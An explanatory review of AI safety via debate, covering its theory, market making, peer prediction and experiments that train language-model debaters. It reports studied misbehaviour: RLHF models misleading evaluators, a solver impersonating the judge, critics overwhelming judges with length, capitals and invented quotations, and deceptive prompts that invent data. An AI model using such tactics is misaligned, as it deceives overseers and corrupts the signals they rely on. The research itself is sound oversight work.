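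The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, when participants were 5 to 20 times the size of a direct judge, the judge did worse than guessing at telling honest participants from deceptive ones, but peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold size difference.

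The method's guarantee covers a participant who deceives while the others are honest, but not several who deceive together and so make one another's answers easier to predict. In the training experiment, only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive.

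## Why an honest debater should win, and when that fails

In adversarial debate, two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge, usually a person or a weaker model. The judge's verdict decides which system earns the reward. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge unaided.

The verdict then acts as a selection rule. Suppose a fraction h of debaters are always honest and the rest always argue for a false answer. Debaters meet in random pairs, and each type grows in proportion to how often it wins. If an honest debater beats a dishonest one with probability v, replicator dynamics gives

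new honest share = h × (1 + (1 − h)(2v − 1)).

The case for debate depends on whether honest debaters win more than half of their contests with liars. The share of honest debaters grows if v, the fraction of these contests they win, is above one half, and shrinks if v is below it. Starting from 50%, the honest share reaches 89% after ten rounds if v is 60%, and falls to 11% if v is 40%.

### The argument for honesty

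In Irving and colleagues' debate game, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. Nobody assigns sides, so neither debater has to lie. After training, developers can use a debater's opening answer without running the debate.

Debate is a zero-sum game, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, and the judge does not have to find them herself. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to defend every part of a false story while the opponent only needs to refute one. The judge must also be able to tell who is right about the last and narrowest point in dispute. If both conditions hold, a debater does best by giving an answer that nobody can refute, so both should tell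 the truth in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might change her mind after each statement, so the debate continues until one side has nothing to add. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough objection to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate short by limiting it to a single line of argument.

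### Checking a huge claim one step at a time

Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can settle a claim that the judge could never check in full. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are really six. She has to split the range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half in turn:

| Alice's claims | True numbers | Bob disputes |
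|---|---|---|
| 4 primes in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 1 prime in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 1 prime in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | neither is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the error elsewhere, but if a total is false, the count for at least one of its halves must be false too. If she had said six, she could have given true numbers at every step, and Bob would have had nothing to refute. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the same debate takes only about 330 steps.

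Irving and colleagues' general result covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the question's length, even if this takes exponentially long. They prove that for any such problem there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfectly played debate gives the right answer. The proof uses the standard fact that any problem in PSPACE can be restated as a question about a game. Does Alice have a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on, until a quick final check succeeds? The debaters play the moves and the judge runs the check. A judge who hears only one side can settle only the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

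The judge does not have to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any question that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In one example, a computation has about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit pointer, that gate's output and its two inputs, a total of 23 bits.

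Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. The debaters were search programs that could consult the judge in advance, so the result is weak evidence about trained systems. The liar also had to name its false digit at the start, and it did much better without this rule.

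### Flaws that nobody can find

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A debater with ordinary limits may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but he can only guess which. If Alice divides the range he picks into ten again, and they repeat this until he has picked six times, the chance that all his picks were right is one in a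 million.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up when people debated physics questions. A liar can often create it on purpose. To defend a false claim F, she picks an unrelated statement A that nobody can settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. She can then split each statement in two so that exactly one of the resulting statements is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and a judge who checks one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

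An honest argument can look the same, because it may also need a thousand steps, and a dishonest opponent can claim that one of them is wrong without saying which. Spot checks will almost always find nothing wrong in either case. If the judge tends to trust long arguments, liars can win with them, and if she tends to distrust them, honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes long to explain.

### Doubly-efficient debate

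One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make one debater, Alice, write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, points to a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error by going through the steps in order, which takes about as long as writing them. An honest debater can therefore win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

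A second version allows for disagreement between human judges. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these percentages could add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore assumes that if every human judgement shifts by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of judgements needed grows with K². Even if K is 1, resolving one disputed step would take about 20 million judgements under the published settings, so a practical version would have to accept a much rougher check.

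The bigger limitation is that someone has to write out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person could check may be too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own computation is short. This protocol doesn't help a debater who knows the truth but can't write out the argument for it.

### Prover-estimator debate

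*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the argument short by letting Bob express doubt without locating the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and whatever one gains the other loses:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob states how likely each answer is, and Alice has that probability of receiving an opening reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
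3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and Alice gains or loses according to the gap between this verdict and Bob's last probability.

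Suppose Alice's answer is false and depends on ten smaller claims, one of which is false, although neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and her answer no chance. If Alice picks one claim and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. She gains nothing on average, so Bob can defeat her argument without finding the false claim.

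Now suppose that all ten claims are true and Alice knows it, but Bob expresses the same doubts. Alice can pick any claim, say that 90% is too low, and be certain to gain 0.1. But she has already lost the whole opening reward because of Bob's doubts. The protocol therefore makes the rewards larger in each round by a factor ρ, which measures how much small doubts can add up. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the larger claim has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. For an argument that needs all ten claims, ρ is 10. For the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

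With these rewards, an honest Alice who knows the answers to all her smaller claims can expect to earn at least the full opening reward. If she is right on only 70% of questions, Bob can hold her average to about 70% of that reward. He needs more computing power than Alice to do this. The theoretical limit on how much more he needs grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round.

The training signal is weak if ρ is large. Over five rounds with ten smaller claims each, a Bob who picks claims at random would need about 100,000 debates to catch a single hidden flaw. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 1,000 debates for a useful signal.

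An honest Alice can lose if she knows only delicate arguments, in which a small doubt about one step overturns the conclusion. Mathematical proofs are often like this, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them with software. Their theorem also concerns averages over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about any one of them. An earlier version of their paper had an error in the main proof, which the July 2026 version fixes by redefining what makes an argument stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers another protocol, with guarantees that hold in the worst case and for a stronger kind of equilibrium.

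### When the judge gets it wrong

All these protocols depend on the judge being right about the last step, at least on average. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. If the judge believes something that both debaters know is false, the honest one may not be able to change her mind. They also expect trouble when a conclusion depends on many pieces of weak evidence, because a debate explores only one piece. They suggest choosing better judges, training them or taking a majority vote, though a vote does not help if most judges make the same mistake.

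Judges probably make better decisions on some subjects than on others. Suppose half of all questions are about science, where an honest debater beats a liar 90% of the time, and half are about politics, where the honest debater wins only 30% of the time. A debater who is always honest then wins 60% of contests against one who always lies. But a debater who is honest about science and lies about politics would match the always-honest debater on science and beat them 70% of the time on politics. Selecting debaters by verdicts would therefore replace the honest ones with ones who lie on subjects where the judge usually favors the liar.

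The argument for honesty also assumes that debaters care only about winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines debaters who stay honest and follow the rules but pursue other aims by choosing what information to reveal. A judge who looks only for false statements would not penalise them.

### Reaching an honest equilibrium

Even if honesty is the equilibrium, training may not reach it. Learning theory gives one reason for hope, which is that if both players in a zero-sum game use no-regret algorithms, their average play over time approaches an equilibrium. The multiplicative-weights algorithm has this property, but it has to keep a weight for every possible argument, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit messages.

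*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that each debater can search for the best reply to everything the opponent has argued so far. Exact search alone does not efficiently guarantee low regret, but adding random noise to the payoffs before each search does. With N possible arguments, regret after T rounds is then of order √(T ln N). For 1,000-bit messages and a million rounds, this is about 0.026 per round, ignoring constants. The paper also reports that adding noise improved the outcome of debates between language models in some settings.

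*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) starts from the observation that most possible messages are nonsense, and assumes that a small set of r arguments always earns more than all the others. Its algorithm finds good arguments by repeatedly searching for best replies, and its regret within this set depends on r instead of the total number of arguments, N. This holds for a demanding kind of regret, which compares what a player earned with what she would have earned if she had replaced each argument, every time she used it, with the best substitute.

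Neither result implies that the debaters become honest. The judge sets the payoffs, so if she rewards flattery, the small set of good arguments will be flattering ones. The convergence also applies to an average over all of training, while developers usually deploy the latest version of a model. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the moves forever even though each plays every move a third of the time on average. Irving and colleagues describe a similar risk in debate, where debaters learn to be honest, forget how to answer liars and then lose to the next liar.

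### Learning what the judge accepts

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this earlier work never requires the debaters to learn how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters start with only a list of possible judges. In each round, a proposer answers a new or repeated question, a responder argues against the answer, and both see the verdict. They learn the true answer only as far as the verdicts reveal it.

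In one of their examples, opposition helps the proposer learn. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question every round. The proposer can use one of two arguments: one proves the right answer, and the other leaves the verdict to the responder. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only after losing. It has a 25% chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the responder always gives in, this combination wins every round and the proposer never corrects its answer, but if the responder always resists, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

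In another example, opponents never learn but cooperating debaters do. One question comes up repeatedly, and the judge always answers it correctly, whatever the debaters say. There are also infinitely many other questions, and the answer to each is no. On each of these, only one of two arguments proves the answer, and nothing indicates which. Against a determined responder, a proposer may lose half of these rounds, and no strategy can guarantee better. A proposer who also guesses at random on the repeated question has the same worst case. If only the repeated question comes up, that proposer is wrong half the time forever, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

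This failure results partly from how Lechner and colleagues define a good opponent. A proposer that remembered the answer to the repeated question would do equally well in the worst case and would also make at most one mistake. The example therefore shows that a proposer can do as well as possible in the worst case without learning, but not that opposition prevents learning.

Lechner and colleagues suggest developing training methods in which agents cooperate, but their cooperating debaters already share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible. A developer who does not know the true answers cannot reward debaters for making fewer mistakes, only for verdicts.

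Even a few possible errors by the judge can lead to many more mistakes by the debaters. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments for a claim, and either exactly one of them is valid or the claim is false. Cooperating debaters who test two arguments per round need 20 rounds to test them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no while they do so, they make 10 mistakes. If the judge may wrongly reject a valid argument up to five times, the debaters have to test every argument six times, which takes 120 rounds and leads to 60 mistakes if the claim is false.

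Lechner and colleagues generalise this example. For any constant d, there is a learning problem in which the best strategy makes at most d mistakes if all verdicts are right, but k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average. If 1% of verdicts are wrong and d is 20, the debaters' error rate could be around 20%, ignoring constant factors. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each round, k wrong answers eventually lead to only slightly more than k mistakes.

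### Paying for forecasts of the judge

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* proposes an alternative to debate. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model gives the person an argument meant to move her as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker updates its prediction, and this repeats until no argument changes it. No one has to choose a winner, and the market maker does best by honestly forecasting the person's final opinion.

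But the judge's final opinion may be wrong. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%, and she would put it at 80% after hearing every argument. A market maker that reports 80% gets no penalty, while one that reports 10% gets a Brier-style penalty of 0.49. Selection on these scores favours accurate forecasts of her opinion, so a truthful market maker survives only where she would reach the truth too. Market making may even be harder for her than debate, since she has to form an opinion on the whole question instead of deciding who was right about one narrow point.

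In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a version with language models and no human judge. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy argued for changing it. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 20 percentage points of one another. By this rule, predictions of 45%, 60% and 55% would count as settled, even though the more likely answer changes after the first prediction.

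On the TruthfulQA benchmark, accuracy rose from the first prediction to the last by an average of 6.1 percentage points for Qwen models, 5.0 for Llama models and 2.7 for GPT models. The largest Llama model gained 17 points on that benchmark, while one GPT model lost accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate. However, they assumed that both copies acted in good faith and did not test the method against a deceptive copy.

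## What happens to honesty when debaters are trained to win

Experiments that reward models for winning debates can test whether honest debaters beat liars often enough to become more common. They can also test whether a judge's verdicts stay reliable after the debaters learn what the judge accepts.

### Training without an opponent

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second predicts people will favor. If people overlook certain errors, the first model can get more reward by making them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better.

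Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two small models. One argued for an answer to a question about a long passage, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers about a passage, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After training, they approved of the models' work more often, although it was hardly more accurate:

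| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Ratings of general chat | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests of each program | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

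In the first case, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The reading model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests the evaluators tended to try.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results. They attribute much of the effect to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but their findings make the figures in the table weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

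### Early experiments with opponents

Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing errors. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story. In this kind of test, the debaters can show the judge certified quotations, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and using the most convincing one, the judge chose the right answer more often.

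Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped less when the judge could see the whole problem, as in mathematics or coding. Debate had only a small advantage over consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier gains came from showing the judge hidden evidence rather than from helping it check an argument.

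Neither study trained the debaters. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly increase judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report an increase, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, after training a model to debate against itself. In both training experiments, debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The experiments can therefore show that judges make better choices, but not that debaters learn to pick the true answer when they are free to choose.

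### A solver and a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the first debater choose its own answer. They trained one model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve mathematics problems as Alice and to criticise Alice's solutions as Bob. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

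The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge could solve about 67% of them itself. Alice began slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. The highest accuracy on new problems was:

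| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and verified answers. They made a larger difference after Alice's accuracy peaked. Her accuracy then stayed close to its peak with Bob, but fell without him while her reward kept rising. This matters because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

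Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the two are unrelated. For example, suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them along with 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation is 0.69. If Alice learns to make wrong solutions more convincing and the judge accepts 24 of them instead of 6, her average reward rises from 69% to 87%. The correlation falls to 0.14, although she still gets 70 right. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

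When she had no opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as her opponent, Alice did not learn these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

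Bob became less honest. His standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only errors that affected the answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. He behaved the same way when a different prompt told him to present the strongest case against Alice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, accept that Bob may lie as long as his attacks help to make Alice accurate, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer. The experiment shows that a solver can become more accurate when it faces a critic who has stopped being honest.

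Kenton and colleagues also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes revealed the instruction. But right answers received more reward, so training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without it. They describe this as a relatively mild test, since it doesn't cover misaligned behaviour that a model has learned. It also wouldn't detect an agent that answers accurately in training and waits for a better moment to mislead.

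The two-point difference in peak accuracy comes from only seven training runs, four with Bob and three without. The runs also used different word limits and prompts. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent half of each training step on Bob. This slower training may have delayed some of the reward hacking.

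The debaters did not appear to keep returning to earlier strategies, as Irving and colleagues had feared they would. When the researchers matched each version of Alice and Bob against opponents from slightly earlier or later in training, they saw no clear cycles. These comparisons could have missed a cycle that took much longer to complete.

### Critics who exploit the judge

Bob's critiques in these runs had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, Bob often wrote in bold or capitals and insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic mistake.

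Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will by default produce debaters that exploit the judge, unless developers restrict them. Limiting the length of critiques can keep a debater from overwhelming the judge, but it may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a solver and a critic on easier competition problems. The solver became more accurate, and with a weak judge it improved more than a solver trained without a critic. But the critic learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

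A solver can improve even while the judge becomes less accurate. Suppose half of the solver's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so 65% of its verdicts are correct. Under replicator dynamics, right answers would grow from 50% to 60% of the total in one round. Suppose instead that a harsh critic persuades the judge to accept only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls to 60%, but right answers would grow from 50% to 75% of the total because they are three times as likely to be accepted as wrong ones.

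Real training algorithms don't follow this formula exactly, but they also tend to reinforce right answers if those win more often. If the critic wins every debate, right and wrong answers get the same reward, so the solver no longer learns anything about mathematics from it.

Several differences may explain why the judge became unreliable sooner in the experiment by Wells and colleagues:

- Their critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words, while Bob had at most 150 words.
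- Their weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was much smaller than the debaters, which had 30 billion parameters. A stronger judge delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it.
- Their debaters could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers restricted the debaters' reasoning, which may have made it harder to find real errors.

The length of the critiques is a plausible main cause, since Bob also overwhelmed the judge when he had no length limit. But the two experiments differ in too many ways for us to measure how much each factor contributed, and the results from Wells and colleagues come from a single random starting point.

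### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to stop liars from hiding a flaw in a long argument. They used questions about long passages and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger models checked the final claims in place of a person.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate, it gave every claim a probability close to 50%, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one. The prover behaved much like the untrained model, and its average reward remained around zero or below. Training the largest model for 120 steps took four days.

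Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not automatically produce behaviour that models can learn. They attribute the failure to the mismatch between theory and training, not just to the small scale of their experiment. But they also list small models, short debates and limited computing power among the likely causes, and say the results do not refute the protocol.

The training also differed from the game in the theory. The estimator learned to match the checkers' verdicts, so it did not compete for the prover's reward. Since the prover never learned to exploit the estimator, the experiment provides little evidence about whether honest or dishonest provers would win. It does show that weak models may not play the game well enough for its incentives to matter.

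### Selecting arguments and prompts

Researchers can also select for winning without changing a model's weights. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment selected this way as a cheaper substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted whichever of several solutions the judge rated highest.

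On coding problems, stronger selection led the judge to accept more solutions, but the solutions became less accurate. When the judge also read a critique of each solution, selection improved accuracy. Using the most damaging of several critiques rather than an ordinary one made almost no further difference. A reply from the solver raised accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on mathematical proofs.

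These results suggest that developers may not need to train the critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, because in preliminary runs Alice did no better with a fixed critic than with none. A solver that trains for many steps may learn which errors a fixed critic misses. Picking the best of ten or twenty answers gives the solver much less opportunity to do so, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its selection may have been too weak to show the benefit of a trained critic.

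In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used selection to improve the debaters' prompts. They started with 35 prompts in seven styles, including logic, emotional appeal and deception. Copies of a model followed these prompts in debates about stories that the judge could not read. In each of 20 generations, they removed the worst half of the prompts in each style and asked a model to write new ones based on the rest.

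The researchers compared two ways of ranking the prompts. In one, each prompt gained rating points by winning debates, whichever side it had to defend. In the other, two prompts formed a team, and both gained points when the judge found the right answer. They then measured how often the judge was right on questions not used in selection.

Prompts selected for winning usually lost less accuracy on the new questions than prompts selected for truth. The difference was as much as 13.9 points, and the researchers report better results for prompts selected for winning in 83% of conditions. Prompts selected for truth often scored higher on the original questions but fitted them too closely, a serious risk when some training sets contained only three questions. With 100 questions and a model of 32 billion parameters, selection for truth had an advantage of 1.6 points.

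Selection for winning also rewarded deception. In one run with 100 questions, the logical prompts led for most of it, but the deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two generations. The deceptive prompts had started from instructions such as "You invent data", and the judge could not check invented details against the story. They could not entirely displace the logical prompts, because the researchers selected within each style separately. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone.

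The researchers also report a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy when both debaters used that prompt. The data include a group of prompts that they deliberately made inept by removing the best performers in each generation. Such a group can produce a high correlation even if winning is a poor guide to truth among the good prompts.

### Arguing for what a model believes

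According to the theory of debate, lying should be harder than refuting a lie. But a model that defends a wrong answer is lying only if it believes the answer is wrong. So in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured models' opinions before the debates. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

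All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it usually rated the arguments for the side the model disagreed with as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. If a developer rewarded individual arguments by such ratings, training could reinforce arguments the model does not believe.

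The advantage debaters have when they argue for what they believe may partly reflect the judge's opinions. When both debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. If debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, they would win more often when defending their beliefs, even if they argued no better. The experiment also cannot show whether the judge became more accurate, because the questions have no agreed answers.

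Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. The models often chose the judge's side, but did so far less often without the description. Training on verdicts could encourage this behaviour on subjects where the judge is wrong.

### What makes a verdict reliable

Whether right answers win more often than wrong ones depends partly on the judge's ability. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its explanations to fewer than 50 words. Without an opponent, Alice quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding Bob as an opponent slowed this, and letting Alice reply to him slowed it further. With all three turns, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had against Bob under the standard judge. The reply made no difference under the standard judge, whose verdicts were already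 reliable.

People may benefit from debate more than some AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single model's argument for one answer did not improve it. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

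Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. Both models answered most questions correctly beforehand, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

If debaters were copied based on people's verdicts, an accuracy of 57.6% would be enough for honest debaters to spread. But Claude had not been trained on these judges' verdicts, and people's accuracy might fall once the debaters learned which arguments judges accept.

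The rules also have to give both debaters a fair chance. In the 2025 experiment on models' opinions, the second speaker had a significant advantage in five of six pairings when the debaters took turns. Bob also has this advantage because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution. Word limits and replies can reduce the advantage, but a reply gives Alice another chance to manipulate the judge. With the weakened judge, she used her reply to accuse Bob in capital letters.

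Even in a balanced debate, a good objection helps only if the judge can check it and does so. Elasky and colleagues tested this without training the debaters. A stronger model proposed an answer, a copy of it said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the answer. They scored the judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
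|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two differences are within the margin of error. A judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict whether it benefited from a critic. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked answers much less often once a critic was involved, tending to summarise the objections instead.

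In the successful pairings, critics mainly helped judges reject wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed. This is useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces the error.

The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed together in two of them, so its results cannot separate the effect of the critic's ability from that of the judge's willingness to check. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps once the judge reaches a minimum level of ability.

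Checking also failed in Kenton and colleagues' study, where Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and the weakened judge often accepted them even though it had the solution.

Pointing out a real error may not decide the debate either. In this experiment, the judge ruled only on Alice's final answer, which can be right even if one of her steps is wrong. A judge who accepts Bob's objection to a step may therefore still have to solve the problem independently. This removes part of the theoretical advantage of narrowing a debate to one small point.

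In two further tests, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob while Alice stayed fixed. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or its verdicts were too hard to change.

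## Does biological evolution favour true beliefs?

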